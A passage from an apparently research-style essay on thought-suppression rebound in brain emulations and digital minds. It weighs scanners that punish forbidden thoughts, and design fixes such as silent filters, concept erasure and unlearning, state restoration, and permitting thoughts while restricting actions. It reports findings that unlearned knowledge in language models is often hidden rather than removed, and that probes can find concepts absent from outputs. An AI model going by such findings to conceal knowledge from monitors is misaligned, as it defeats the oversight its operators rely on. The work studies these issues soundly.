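An emulated woman might accept the penalty and not try to suppress the thought, in which case no rebound should follow. If she does try, her situation would differ from that of a student with a tape recorder, and several of the differences make a rebound less likely.

#### Running speed

An emulation might run faster or slower than a brain, but speed alone should make no difference to suppression, because the search for distracters and the monitor would speed up or slow down together. Speed would change how outside deadlines feel. If someone expects an answer within three seconds, an emulation running 100 times faster than a brain has the equivalent of five minutes to think, so the deadline hardly counts as a load. An emulation running 65 times slower would have the equivalent of about a twentieth of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues describe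 a human-scale simulation from 2023 that ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. At those speeds, the five-minute bear task would take between five and ten hours.

The speed of the emulation also affects any limit on how many intrusions a person may have. An emulated person who has one intrusion per minute of their own time would, at 100 times normal speed, set off the scanner 100 times per minute of the operators' time.

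#### Freedom from fatigue

A model that tracks only the firing of neurons might leave out whatever chemical changes make a brain tired, and operators could reverse those changes in a more detailed model. Either would help with suppression but would not remove the effect of mental load, because a faithful copy would have the same limited attention as a well-rested person.

#### Years under one ban

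Laboratory suppression usually lasts minutes. At one intrusion a minute for 16 hours a day, a person would have about 350,000 a year. Hardly anyone can live like that, so the rate must fall, but the experiments don't show how quickly or why. Practice might make the search for distracters automatic, as Wegner speculated. Negative cueing would tend to keep the rate high, since after several years almost everything in the person's surroundings would have served as a distracter. If suppression never ends, there is no later period in which a rebound could happen.

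#### Restoration from a saved state

Operators could save the emulation's state before they announce the ban and restore it every morning. The emulation would then lose each day's new associations with the target thought, and with them any rebound due to negative cueing. It would also lose each day's practice at suppression. If the operators instead saved the state halfway through a session, every restored copy would start with the thought already primed and the effort to suppress it already under way. Human volunteers can't be reset like this, so these predictions rest entirely on the theories.

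Together, the differences make the claim about load more plausible than the claim about release. An emulation working to someone else's deadlines and worried about a penalty could easily be short of attention. Its operators determine whether it ever gets a period when it is free to think of anything and still remembers the ban.

### How often a thought comes and how much it hurts

Rebound concerns how often a thought returns, but suffering depends at least as much on what the thought means to the person. A man could think of white bears ten times in an hour without minding, yet be terrified by a single thought of a planned escape. The argument that rebound would cause suffering therefore requires the returning thoughts to be distressing, which white-bear experiments can't show.

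Suppressing a thought can make it less distressing, as it did at first for Mamat and Anderson's volunteers. Koster and colleagues found that suppression made thoughts more distressing when a threat was imminent, a situation closer to waiting for a scanner to impose a penalty. Neither experiment is direct evidence about emulations, but the contrast suggests that the threat matters more than the number of thoughts.

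Consistent with this, Purdon argues that it may be better to treat persistent unwanted thoughts as threats that happen to be inside the person. Psychologists have treated them as products of failed suppression. People attend to threats, so a frightening thought would keep attracting attention whether or not anyone tried to suppress it. On this view fear makes the thought frequent, whereas in the argument frequency causes the suffering. A penalty would make the thought a real threat, and the emulation might then have it often without any ironic process.

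According to *Hidden Complications of Thought Suppression*, suppressing a thought uses up attention even when the thought doesn't come back more often, and because suppression rarely succeeds completely, the person is also distressed by failing. An emulation with several banned thoughts might be worse off, since avoiding each one would leave less attention for avoiding the others. So rebound and suffering could each occur without the other in a scanned emulation.

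#### Whether the emulation feels anything

An emulation could produce more bear thoughts, and ring a bell for each one, without having any experiences, but it could suffer only if it were conscious. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argues that a system's experiences depend only on its functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, and not on what they are made of. A description of that organisation specifies how many parts there are, what states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. It must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave, and Chalmers thinks that for a brain, describing individual neurons is probably enough.

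Chalmers assumes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy with the same organisation would have no experiences. He then imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience vanishes, it must either vanish suddenly when one chip goes in, which would be unlike any known law of nature, or fade gradually. If it fades, someone halfway through will complain of a throbbing headache while feeling only a twinge. That person is conscious and thinks clearly, yet is wrong about everything they feel. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the starting assumption, although he says the argument is not a proof.

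The gradual replacement argument implies that if an emulation says a returning thought is unbearable, for the same internal reasons the original person would, it probably does find the thought unbearable. People who doubt that computers can feel pain would have to accept that someone whose brain was half replaced by computer parts could be badly wrong about their own pain.

Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle could be true and still give no computer any experiences, because the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to realise the organisation that consciousness requires. Chalmers also imagines one chip for each neuron, so the parts of the copy correspond to parts of the brain. Software may lack this correspondence. CerebroSim, for example, saves memory by regenerating each synapse from a random seed whenever it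 is needed to deliver a signal, instead of storing it. An emulation that worked this way would have the right pattern of causes in the abstract, but it is debatable whether the computer would contain physical parts that match the pattern. Chalmers's argument makes suffering in a faithful emulation likely enough to take seriously, but it leaves room for reasonable doubt.

### The detection problem

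Suppose an emulated woman is forbidden to think of white bears. She obeys, and checks now and then that she isn't thinking of them. To check, her mind has to hold some representation of a white bear, and a scanner that detects it may record a violation even though she obeyed.

Experiments on people suggest that an emulated human mind could rebound under scanning. The Association for Psychological Science's *Controlling Our Thoughts Is Harder Than It Seems* describes work from Joel Pearson's laboratory at the University of New South Wales, in which people tried not to think of an object and pressed a button if they failed. The researchers could still measure a sensory trace of the object in people who never pressed the button. The trace disappeared when people thought of something else instead, such as a white cloud. Anyone relying on a scanner sensitive enough to register the trace would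 have concluded that these people had disobeyed, though they believed, perhaps correctly, that they had obeyed. Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes similarly detected forbidden concepts in language models whose texts never mentioned them.

A penalty makes the problem worse because it gives the person a reason to check more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman checks her thoughts 60 times in an hour and has three real intrusions. If the scanner catches 95% of the intrusions and mistakes 10% of the checks for intrusions, it will report about nine violations, six of them false. If fear of the penalty makes her check 120 times, it will report about 15, 12 of them false, even though she has had no more real intrusions. If each penalty prompted more than ten further checks, those checks would lead on average to more than one further penalty, and the number of reports would keep climbing.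 If the checking also primed the thought, real intrusions would rise as well.

The problem may remain in an emulation even though its operators can read every state exactly, because they may not know what the states mean. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that emulating a brain requires rather little understanding of it. In principle, people could have a complete record of the brain's parts and their interactions without knowing how they produce thoughts. The operators would have to build a detector by asking the emulation to think of white bears and looking for what changes. The detector would respond to thoughts of white bears, but it might also respond when the emulation checks for those thoughts.

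To distinguish checking for a thought of a bear from having one, the operators would need examples of the emulation checking without thinking of a bear. They would have to rely on the emulation's own reports to label those examples, and people don't always notice their own intrusive thoughts. Perhaps a thought a person is having spreads to more of the brain than the monitor's specification of what to look for. If so, a scanner could count a violation only when it had evidence that the idea had reached the processes behind speech and planning. Whether the brain separates the two that clearly is an open question.

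### An experiment with copies of one mind

Emulation would allow an experiment that is impossible with biological people. Researchers would save the state of an emulated person who had agreed to take part, and start two copies from it. Both would hear about the white bear. For the first five minutes, one would try not to think of it while the other thought of anything. For the next five minutes, both could think of anything. The researchers would compare how strongly the two copies represented the bear in each period, using a detector they had built beforehand with a separate copy.

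This would avoid several old problems. The two copies would have the same readiness to report a thought, history with bears and level of fatigue. Neither would have spent an earlier period talking about bears, and neither would need a bell, which might itself remind it of them. A stronger representation of the bear in the suppressing copy than in the other copy would count as immediate enhancement in the first period and as rebound in the second.

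Two copies would not be enough, though. Without random noise in the software, copies that received identical input would stay identical, so any difference between them would have to come from the instruction. But a brain may be chaotic, so a single changed word might lead two copies into different daydreams, one of which happened to involve a zoo. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, and expect emulations of the same brain to drift apart. The researchers would therefore need many copies in each group, each with slightly different noise, to see whether the suppressors differ consistently from the others.

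Researchers testing copies of one emulated person would probably need fewer copies than the 435 people per group that an ordinary experiment needs to detect the average rebound, because much of the variation there comes from lasting differences between people. If, hypothetically, those differences made up 90% of the variation and chance variation within a person the other 10%, about 45 copies per group would be enough. The result would hold only for that person, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other emulated people to learn about humans in general.

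Researchers could also switch off the monitor in some copies, as they might in a language model, if they could find the parts of the brain that check for the bear. On Wegner's theory, these copies would have fewer intrusions under load. Other copies could keep the monitor but have their synapses frozen during suppression, which should remove a rebound that comes from negative cueing.

The ethical objection is that the copies may be people. We could learn about suffering from the experiment only if they have the relevant experiences, and in that case the researchers would be creating about 90 people to give some of them unwanted thoughts. Human volunteers often agree to the bear task, and five minutes of it is mild, but they can leave the room and go home afterwards. A copy would remember agreeing, because it has the original's memories, but it could stop only if the researchers let it, and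 afterwards they would have to keep it running, store it or delete it. Versions with penalties, or with bans that last for years, would be much harder to justify. Sandberg and Bostrom, who call emulation an ideal test bed for neuroscience experiments, left the ethics to later workshops, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't discuss it either.

### Minds that are not copies of a brain

The argument from human experiments doesn't carry over to a digital mind that wasn't copied from a brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains, so a language model doesn't inherit a brain's monitor or its shortage of attention. It might check for a forbidden idea without making the idea more accessible, or it might have some other weakness that people lack. Its reports would be poor evidence either way, because human writing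 is full of people who can't stop thinking about something, and a model trained on it can describe the experience whether or not anything similar happens inside the model.

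## Ways to remove the rebound by design, and their costs

The people who run a digital mind can alter it in ways that nobody can alter a human volunteer. If suppressing a thought backfires in such a mind, they could look for the part responsible and change it. This section compares six kinds of change, each of which has a drawback for the mind. Nobody has tried any of them on an emulation, so the evidence comes from people and language models.

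Suppose a digital mind screens documents for a technical archive. Its operators forbid it to think about a certain weapon design, but they also want it to report any copy that someone submits. These demands conflict even without any ironic process, because the mind needs some description of the design to recognise it. If watching for a thought primes it, as Wegner held, screening would prime the design even if the mind never tried to suppress it.

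### Keeping attention to spare

In Wegner's theory, suppression backfires when the operating process runs short of attention, and the few pooled experiments that added a mental load weakly support this. Operators could therefore keep enough attention available by giving the mind one task at a time, avoiding tight deadlines and dropping any penalty for forbidden thoughts. Dropping the penalty has the smallest downside, since worry about it is a load that the operators impose.

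This could displace much of a person's ordinary thinking. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate the theory, suppression with full attention prevented three bear thoughts out of a total of 60 thoughts, but displaced 45 ordinary ones. Even to have no more bear thoughts than without suppression, the person would have needed 36 of the 60 thoughts to be distracters.

The overhead may be much lower, because a distracter can be useful work. A mathematician absorbed in a proof keeps out thoughts of white bears with no extra effort. But the screener reads technical documents, some of which resemble the design, so its job is a poor source of distracters.

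Operators might add to an emulation's capacity rather than ration it, perhaps by running the search for distracters on extra hardware. That would make the emulation less like the person it copies, and the additional distracters would still compete with everything else for its awareness.

Spare attention also leaves the monitor unchanged. The design stays primed, so it comes to mind whenever the reserve runs out, which is most likely in an emergency, when the operators most need the mind's full attention. Spare attention does not prevent negative cueing either, because the distracters a mind uses become reminders of the design. With spare attention, the screener could still recognise the design but would get through fewer documents.

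### One fixed substitute

Focused distraction targets negative cueing. In the 1987 experiment, students who always distracted themselves by thinking of a red Volkswagen rebounded less than those who chose their own distracters. In a similar version of the think/no-think task, people hold a substitute word in mind to block the forbidden one. According to Niczyporuk, they also forget the blocked word, and interference between the two words may explain the forgetting, possibly along with some inhibition.

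Naming a substitute also seems to help image generators, which have no known monitor. Hwang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion to draw an abstract idea, such as love, without a particular object, such as a cat. It left the object out of 24% of the pictures, and out of 48% when the prompt named another object to include instead.

Castricato and colleagues also gave their chatbots a substitute topic, such as British universities instead of American ones. In test conversations that led towards the forbidden topic, models without any instruction brought it up about a third of the time.

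| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| The same model, after training on corrected replies | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

These figures compare giving an instruction with giving none, so they don't show how much the substitute itself contributed. They do show that a model can learn to follow such instructions on new topics, because the researchers kept the test topics out of training.

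The drawback of using a single substitute thought is that it becomes a reminder of the suppressed one. If negative cueing is right, a mind that spent years turning from thoughts of a weapon to thoughts of baking bread would eventually think of the weapon whenever it encountered bread. It would have one strong reminder instead of hundreds of weaker ones. Operators could limit the damage by choosing a substitute the mind seldom encounters.

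For the screener, the best substitute may be the act of reporting. Niczyporuk describes a treatment for rumination in which patients make if–then plans that attach a new response to each warning sign. The screener could plan to think of the reporting form whenever a document resembles the design, so that the same act would do the screener's job and suppress the thought. But the form would come to remind it of the design, and a well-drilled habit might lead it to report documents that only look similar.

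### A silent filter outside the mind

Operators could also have a separate program do the checking instead of the mind. It would read the mind's states, as a scanner does, and block any thought of the weapon before the mind became aware of it. As with a secret scan, the mind would have nothing to suppress, so no rebound should follow. This would also ease the detection problem, because the mind would no longer hold a description of the target that a scanner could mistake for the thought.

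Research on hypnosis hints that something like this could work in people. In *Hypnotic amnesia and the paradox of intentional forgetting* (1996), Kenneth Bowers and Erik Woody found that highly hypnotisable people given a hypnotic suggestion to forget did not show the paradoxical effects that deliberate suppression produced. Perhaps keeping a thought out backfires only when a person has to work at it. But only a minority of people respond so strongly to hypnosis, and those who do may be keen to report what the hypnotist wants to hear. Hypnotic amnesia also normally lifts when the hypnotist gives an agreed signal, whereas the filter would give the mind no such way to recover the thought.

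The main cost is that the mind can't notice the filter's mistakes. At one thought every five seconds, it would have 11,520 thoughts in a 16-hour day. Suppose that 20 of them concern the weapon, and that the filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would then block about 20 forbidden thoughts and 115 innocent ones. About 85% of what the mind lost would have nothing to do with the weapon, and no one would hear a complaint, because the mind wouldn't know what it had been about to think. Some of the lost thoughts would be steps in an argument, leaving the mind with conclusions that it couldn't justify or with plans that had a gap in the middle. (The brain's own way of blocking a memory may not be clean either, if the amnesic shadow is real.)

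Another difficulty is that a mind that knows about the filter may start guessing what the filter removes, and then it has a target to look out for again. Operators could avoid this by not telling the mind about the filter, but then they would be deceiving it about its own thinking, which is hard to defend if it might count as a person.

In the archive, the filter would have to report the weapon document, because the screener would read it and notice nothing unusual. The screener's judgement, for instance about whether a drawing is a working design or an illustration from a history book, would be unavailable where it matters most. Somebody would have to check the filter's decisions, which would require thinking about the weapon.

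### Deleting the concept

If the mind had no concept of the weapon, there would be nothing to prime. No one can delete a concept from a brain, but researchers try to do it in language models, which they call unlearning or concept erasure. Most methods train the model further on one set of text to forget and another to retain. Others find the parameters that seem to encode the concept and edit them directly.

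#### How much nearby knowledge goes with it

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, used five methods to erase 11 concepts, such as Harry Potter and guns, from two small models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They then tested the models on the erased concept and on related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel for Harry Potter. With the most damaging method, Gemma kept only 38% of its original accuracy on the related subjects. With the best, their own editing method, PISCES, Gemma kept 84% and Llama kept 88%. General knowledge stayed at 97% and 99% of the original, so a broad test of ability would have missed most of the damage.

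The loss of knowledge about neighbouring topics can look worse when the model has to produce an answer instead of recognising one. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 concepts and asked questions in both formats. They tested EMBER, which edits embeddings, the numbers a model first uses to represent each word, and can be added to older methods. When they combined it with one of those methods, Llama's accuracy on the erased concepts fell from 84% to 22% on four-way multiple choice, no better than guessing. On neighbouring topics, it fell from 92% to 82% on multiple choice and from 79% to 56% on open questions.

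In their sample answers, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose after they erased Valentine's Day, but it defined romance as a style of music and fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. After they erased Harry Potter, Gemma correctly answered a question about Prince Harry, but when asked who the main character of Harry Potter was, it requested more context and gave no sign of having lost anything. A mind that had lost a concept this way could not tell anyone what was missing, which is also a drawback of the silent filter.

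#### How often removed knowledge returns

A deleted concept can return when the model learns something else. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlearning That Lasts* with 100 questions about fairly obscure events, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as remembered if the model gave it in reply to any of several rewordings of the question. By that standard, the original three-billion-parameter model knew 76% of the facts. The researchers made it forget them and then trained it further on unrelated text.

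| Method | Facts remembered after unlearning | After unrelated further training | Related facts still known (originally 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 59% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 56% |

GradDiff pushes the model away from its old answers, and about two thirds of the lost facts returned although nobody had tried to restore them. RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on the text to be forgotten, held up well, but it left more facts in place and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 60% to 50%. KL-Div and JensUn both train the model to reply "No idea" and differ in how they measure its distance from that reply. JensUn, which Singh and colleagues devised, did best overall. In a harder test, they retrained the model on two of the five forgotten events for 1,000 steps, and accuracy on the other three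 rose only to 15%.

So lasting deletion seems possible, at least for 100 facts in a small model. Removing a whole concept is harder. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained their models on text about the erased concept, leaving out any passage that answered a test question, Llama regained 93% to 103% of its original accuracy with four of the five methods, and 65% with PISCES. Suslik and colleagues did better by editing the embeddings as well. With their most resistant combination, Llama's multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 29% to 35% after retraining, compared with 70% and 76% after retraining for two older methods.

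Researchers disagree about what brings the knowledge back. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that models regained biosecurity knowledge after training on harmless general text, and regained more after training on more closely related text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, reply that the related texts were also larger, so the models trained on them for longer. With equal training, the advantage mostly disappeared. In one case, lorem ipsum filler text brought back about as much Harry Potter trivia as passages about Harry Potter did.

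Yoon and colleagues think that the form of the sentences in later training matters more than their topic in bringing back forgotten facts. They made a model forget the full names of some invented authors, then trained it either on other facts about those authors or on questions that asked, in the same words, for the names of different authors. The questions brought back the forgotten names much more readily. Rewording the material in many ways before the unlearning reduced this effect.

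The knowledge can return because much unlearning hides it without removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn, during unlearning, to suppress knowledge that is still in the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning barely changed a model's activations in the first two thirds of its layers and altered them sharply only near the output. In effect, these models have acquired their own silent filter. A scanner that read the middle layers might still find the forbidden idea even if the model's answers showed no knowledge of it.

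This differs from rebound in the psychologists' sense, because the model isn't trying to keep anything out and may regain no more than it had before. But the practical result is similar, and it could be worse for a mind that keeps learning, because each day's experience would be further training and nobody could predict which harmless experience would restore the thought.

#### Keeping the concept so that it is easier to control

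Some evidence suggests that a mind may be easier to steer away from something it knows well. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then steered the models away from toxic language by shifting the models' activations during writing. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic writing.

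| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the models trained on 4chan data wrote more toxic text than the clean models. With steering, they wrote much less. Strong steering also made models worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between a weakly steered 4chan model and a strongly steered clean one. The 4chan model's text was less toxic (16.3 against 19.8), and it lost less general ability. The benefit was largest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it shrank above that.

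Li and colleagues explain this by how networks store ideas. A network has more ideas to represent than separate directions in its activations, so ideas share directions. In a toy network they trained, ideas that appeared more often in the training data overlapped less with others. Pushing against an idea that overlaps with others disturbs them too, which may also be why deletion damages nearby knowledge.

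This evidence concerns a style of language, not a body of facts, and the models were small. Li and colleagues also suppressed toxic writing without deleting the knowledge behind it. Still, their models became better at identifying toxic text with more of it in their training data. Conversely, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the training data made models worse at identifying it.

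That rules out deletion for the screener. If the deletion succeeded, the screener would pass the weapon document without comment and would probably misjudge some legitimate engineering papers. If the deletion failed, the screener might recover the design while reading harmless specifications in the same format, and neither it nor its operators would know when that had happened.

### Going back to an earlier state

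Restoring a digital mind to a state saved before the ban would remove the new links between distracters and the target, any increase in the target's accessibility, and any growing belief that it secretly wants to think about the target. So the operators wouldn't need to know which of these causes the rebound.

There is no direct evidence for restoration, but chatbots already work in roughly this way. A conversation doesn't normally change a model's parameters, so the next one starts from the same point unless the operator has stored notes. Any effect of a ban on the activations ends with the conversation. The ban can still cause problems during the conversation, and restoration would likewise not prevent intrusions during suppression.

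Restoration also erases everything else the mind learned in the same period. If the ban lasts five minutes, that may hardly matter. But the screener's ban is permanent, since the document could arrive at any time, so each restoration would erase a whole shift. People with different views of personal identity will disagree about whether the mind merely forgets a day, as people do after heavy sedation, or a short-lived person ceases to exist every evening. Anyone who holds the second view will think this option has the most serious drawback of the six.

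A screener restored each morning would learn of the ban as if for the first time, with no practice at suppression. It could still recognise the weapon on any given day. But if someone submitted a third of the design on each of three days, it would never see the whole, and such split submissions might be the ones that most needed reporting. The operators could keep a log for it to read each morning, but the log would name and describe the weapon, which the restoration was meant to avoid.

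### Permitting the thought and restricting the action

The remaining option is to stop forbidding the thought. The operators would tell the mind that it may think about the design as often as it likes, but may not write it down, build it or pass it on, except in a report. Without an intention to suppress, no monitor starts, and an intrusion breaks no rule. In the study by Wallaert and colleagues, a mental load hardly affected students who had permission to think of the bear if they needed to.

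Clinicians already treat OCD by permitting unwanted thoughts and restricting the actions that follow. People with OCD perform rituals, such as washing their hands, to relieve these thoughts. In exposure and response prevention, patients deliberately bring on the thought and refrain from the ritual. Niczyporuk notes that clinical guidelines recommend exposure-based therapy as a first choice for OCD and post-traumatic stress disorder.

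Acceptance and commitment therapy goes further in accepting the thought. It teaches people to notice unwanted thoughts without fighting or obeying them, while acting on their own values. In *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Versus Progressive Relaxation Training for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Twohig, Hayes and colleagues (2010) assigned 79 adults to eight sessions of one treatment or the other. The symptom scale runs from 0 to 40.

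| Treatment | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and commitment therapy | 24.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Relaxation training | 25.4 | 18.7 | 16.2 |

The improvement lasted, with no sign that tolerating the thoughts made the disorder return. But relaxation is a weak comparison treatment. In a later trial with 58 adults, Twohig and other colleagues added acceptance and commitment therapy to exposure and response prevention, and the combination did no better than exposure and response prevention alone. Teaching acceptance may add little once people face the thought and refrain from the compulsion.

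*Efficacy of Smartphone Applications for Smoking Cessation* (Bricker, Watson and colleagues, 2020) more directly compares accepting an urge with avoiding it. In this trial, 2,415 smokers each received one of two apps. One taught them to accept urges to smoke without acting on them, and the other, based on official US guidelines, taught them to avoid whatever triggered the urges. A year later, 28% of the first group and 21% of the second said they had not smoked for 30 days. People also opened the acceptance app more often, so part of its advantage may have come from being a better app rather than from teaching acceptance.

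None of these trials measured rebound, and acceptance may not make a thought rarer. When Marcks and Woods (2005) asked people to accept their intrusive thoughts, they felt less discomfort but had the thoughts as often as before. That result would satisfy a digital mind but not an operator who counts how often a scanner detects the thought. An operator who chooses acceptance has to stop treating the thought as an offence.

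#### Changing the reaction without the thought

Decoded neurofeedback separates a thought from its effects in another way. A computer reads people's brain activity and rewards them for producing certain patterns. In *Towards an Unconscious Neural Reinforcement Intervention for Common Fears*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018) studied people who feared particular animals, like snakes or spiders. The researchers used other people's brain responses to predict the pattern the feared animal would produce in each participant, so participants never had to look at the animal during training. Participants lay in a brain scanner and tried to earn a larger reward by any mental effort they liked, without knowing that the reward grew as their brain activity came closer to the pattern for the feared animal.

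Afterwards, that animal produced lower skin conductance and a weaker response in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. These are physical responses, so they don't show that people felt less afraid. The procedure is close to the reverse of a scanner that punishes forbidden thoughts, because it rewarded each occurrence of the pattern, kept the target secret, and left people able to recognise a spider. An emulation's operators might use something similar to weaken the fear that a thought causes without removing the thought. They would also be changing the mind's reactions without its knowledge, unless it had agreed beforehand, as the volunteers had agreed to take part.

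#### What permission costs

A mind permitted to think a thought has to live with it, which can be harmful. Niczyporuk warns that confronting a memory may hurt people who have just been through a trauma, and notes that clinicians recommend tasks that occupy their attention instead. Permission can also endanger others. An obsession about harming someone is usually a false alarm, so letting the person think about it carries little risk. But a weapon design is dangerous in itself, and a mind that rehearses it freely will know it better, which makes it a better target for anyone trying to steal the design.

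Restricting action could also backfire. Researchers have reported paradoxical effects when people try to control movements and emotions, as well as thoughts. A screener under pressure might type the detail it was trying to leave out. An outside check on its messages could catch such slips. This check would be less harmful than a silent filter on the screener's thoughts, because the screener would see when it blocked a message and could object if it was wrong.

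As a compromise, therapists who treat chronic worry have patients postpone each worry to a set time and place. The screener could likewise put off thinking about the design until a daily review, when it would compare the day's suspicious documents with the design. On Wegner's theory, postponing would prime the design in the meantime, but any rebound would come during the review, when the screener is supposed to think about the design. If a document could not wait, though, the screener would have to break the rule to report it.

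Permission suits the screener best. The screener could read the document, think about it as long as needed, judge whether the design would work, and report it. The operators would have to rely on controlling what it sends and protecting what it knows.

### The options side by side

| Option | What it acts on | Evidence | Cost to the mind | The weapon screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare attention | The operating process | A few experiments with a mental load | Less attention for everything else | Recognises and reports, but works slowly and may lapse in an emergency |
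| One fixed substitute | Negative cueing | One small experiment with people; partial success in image generators and chatbots | The substitute becomes a reminder | Reports well if reporting is the substitute, but may report too much |
| Silent filter | The monitor | A hint from hypnosis | Gaps and errors that it can't notice | Recognises nothing, so the filter has to report |
| Deletion | The target thought | Many tests on small language models, none on people | Loses nearby knowledge and may regain the thought without warning | Can't recognise the design |
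| Earlier saved state | Everything suppression leaves behind | None that is direct | Loses all that it learned in the period | Recognises a single copy, but misses a design sent in parts over several days |
| Permission to think | The intention to suppress | Trials with OCD patients and smokers, which did not measure rebound | The thought keeps coming | Recognises, judges and reports, but keeps the design in memory |
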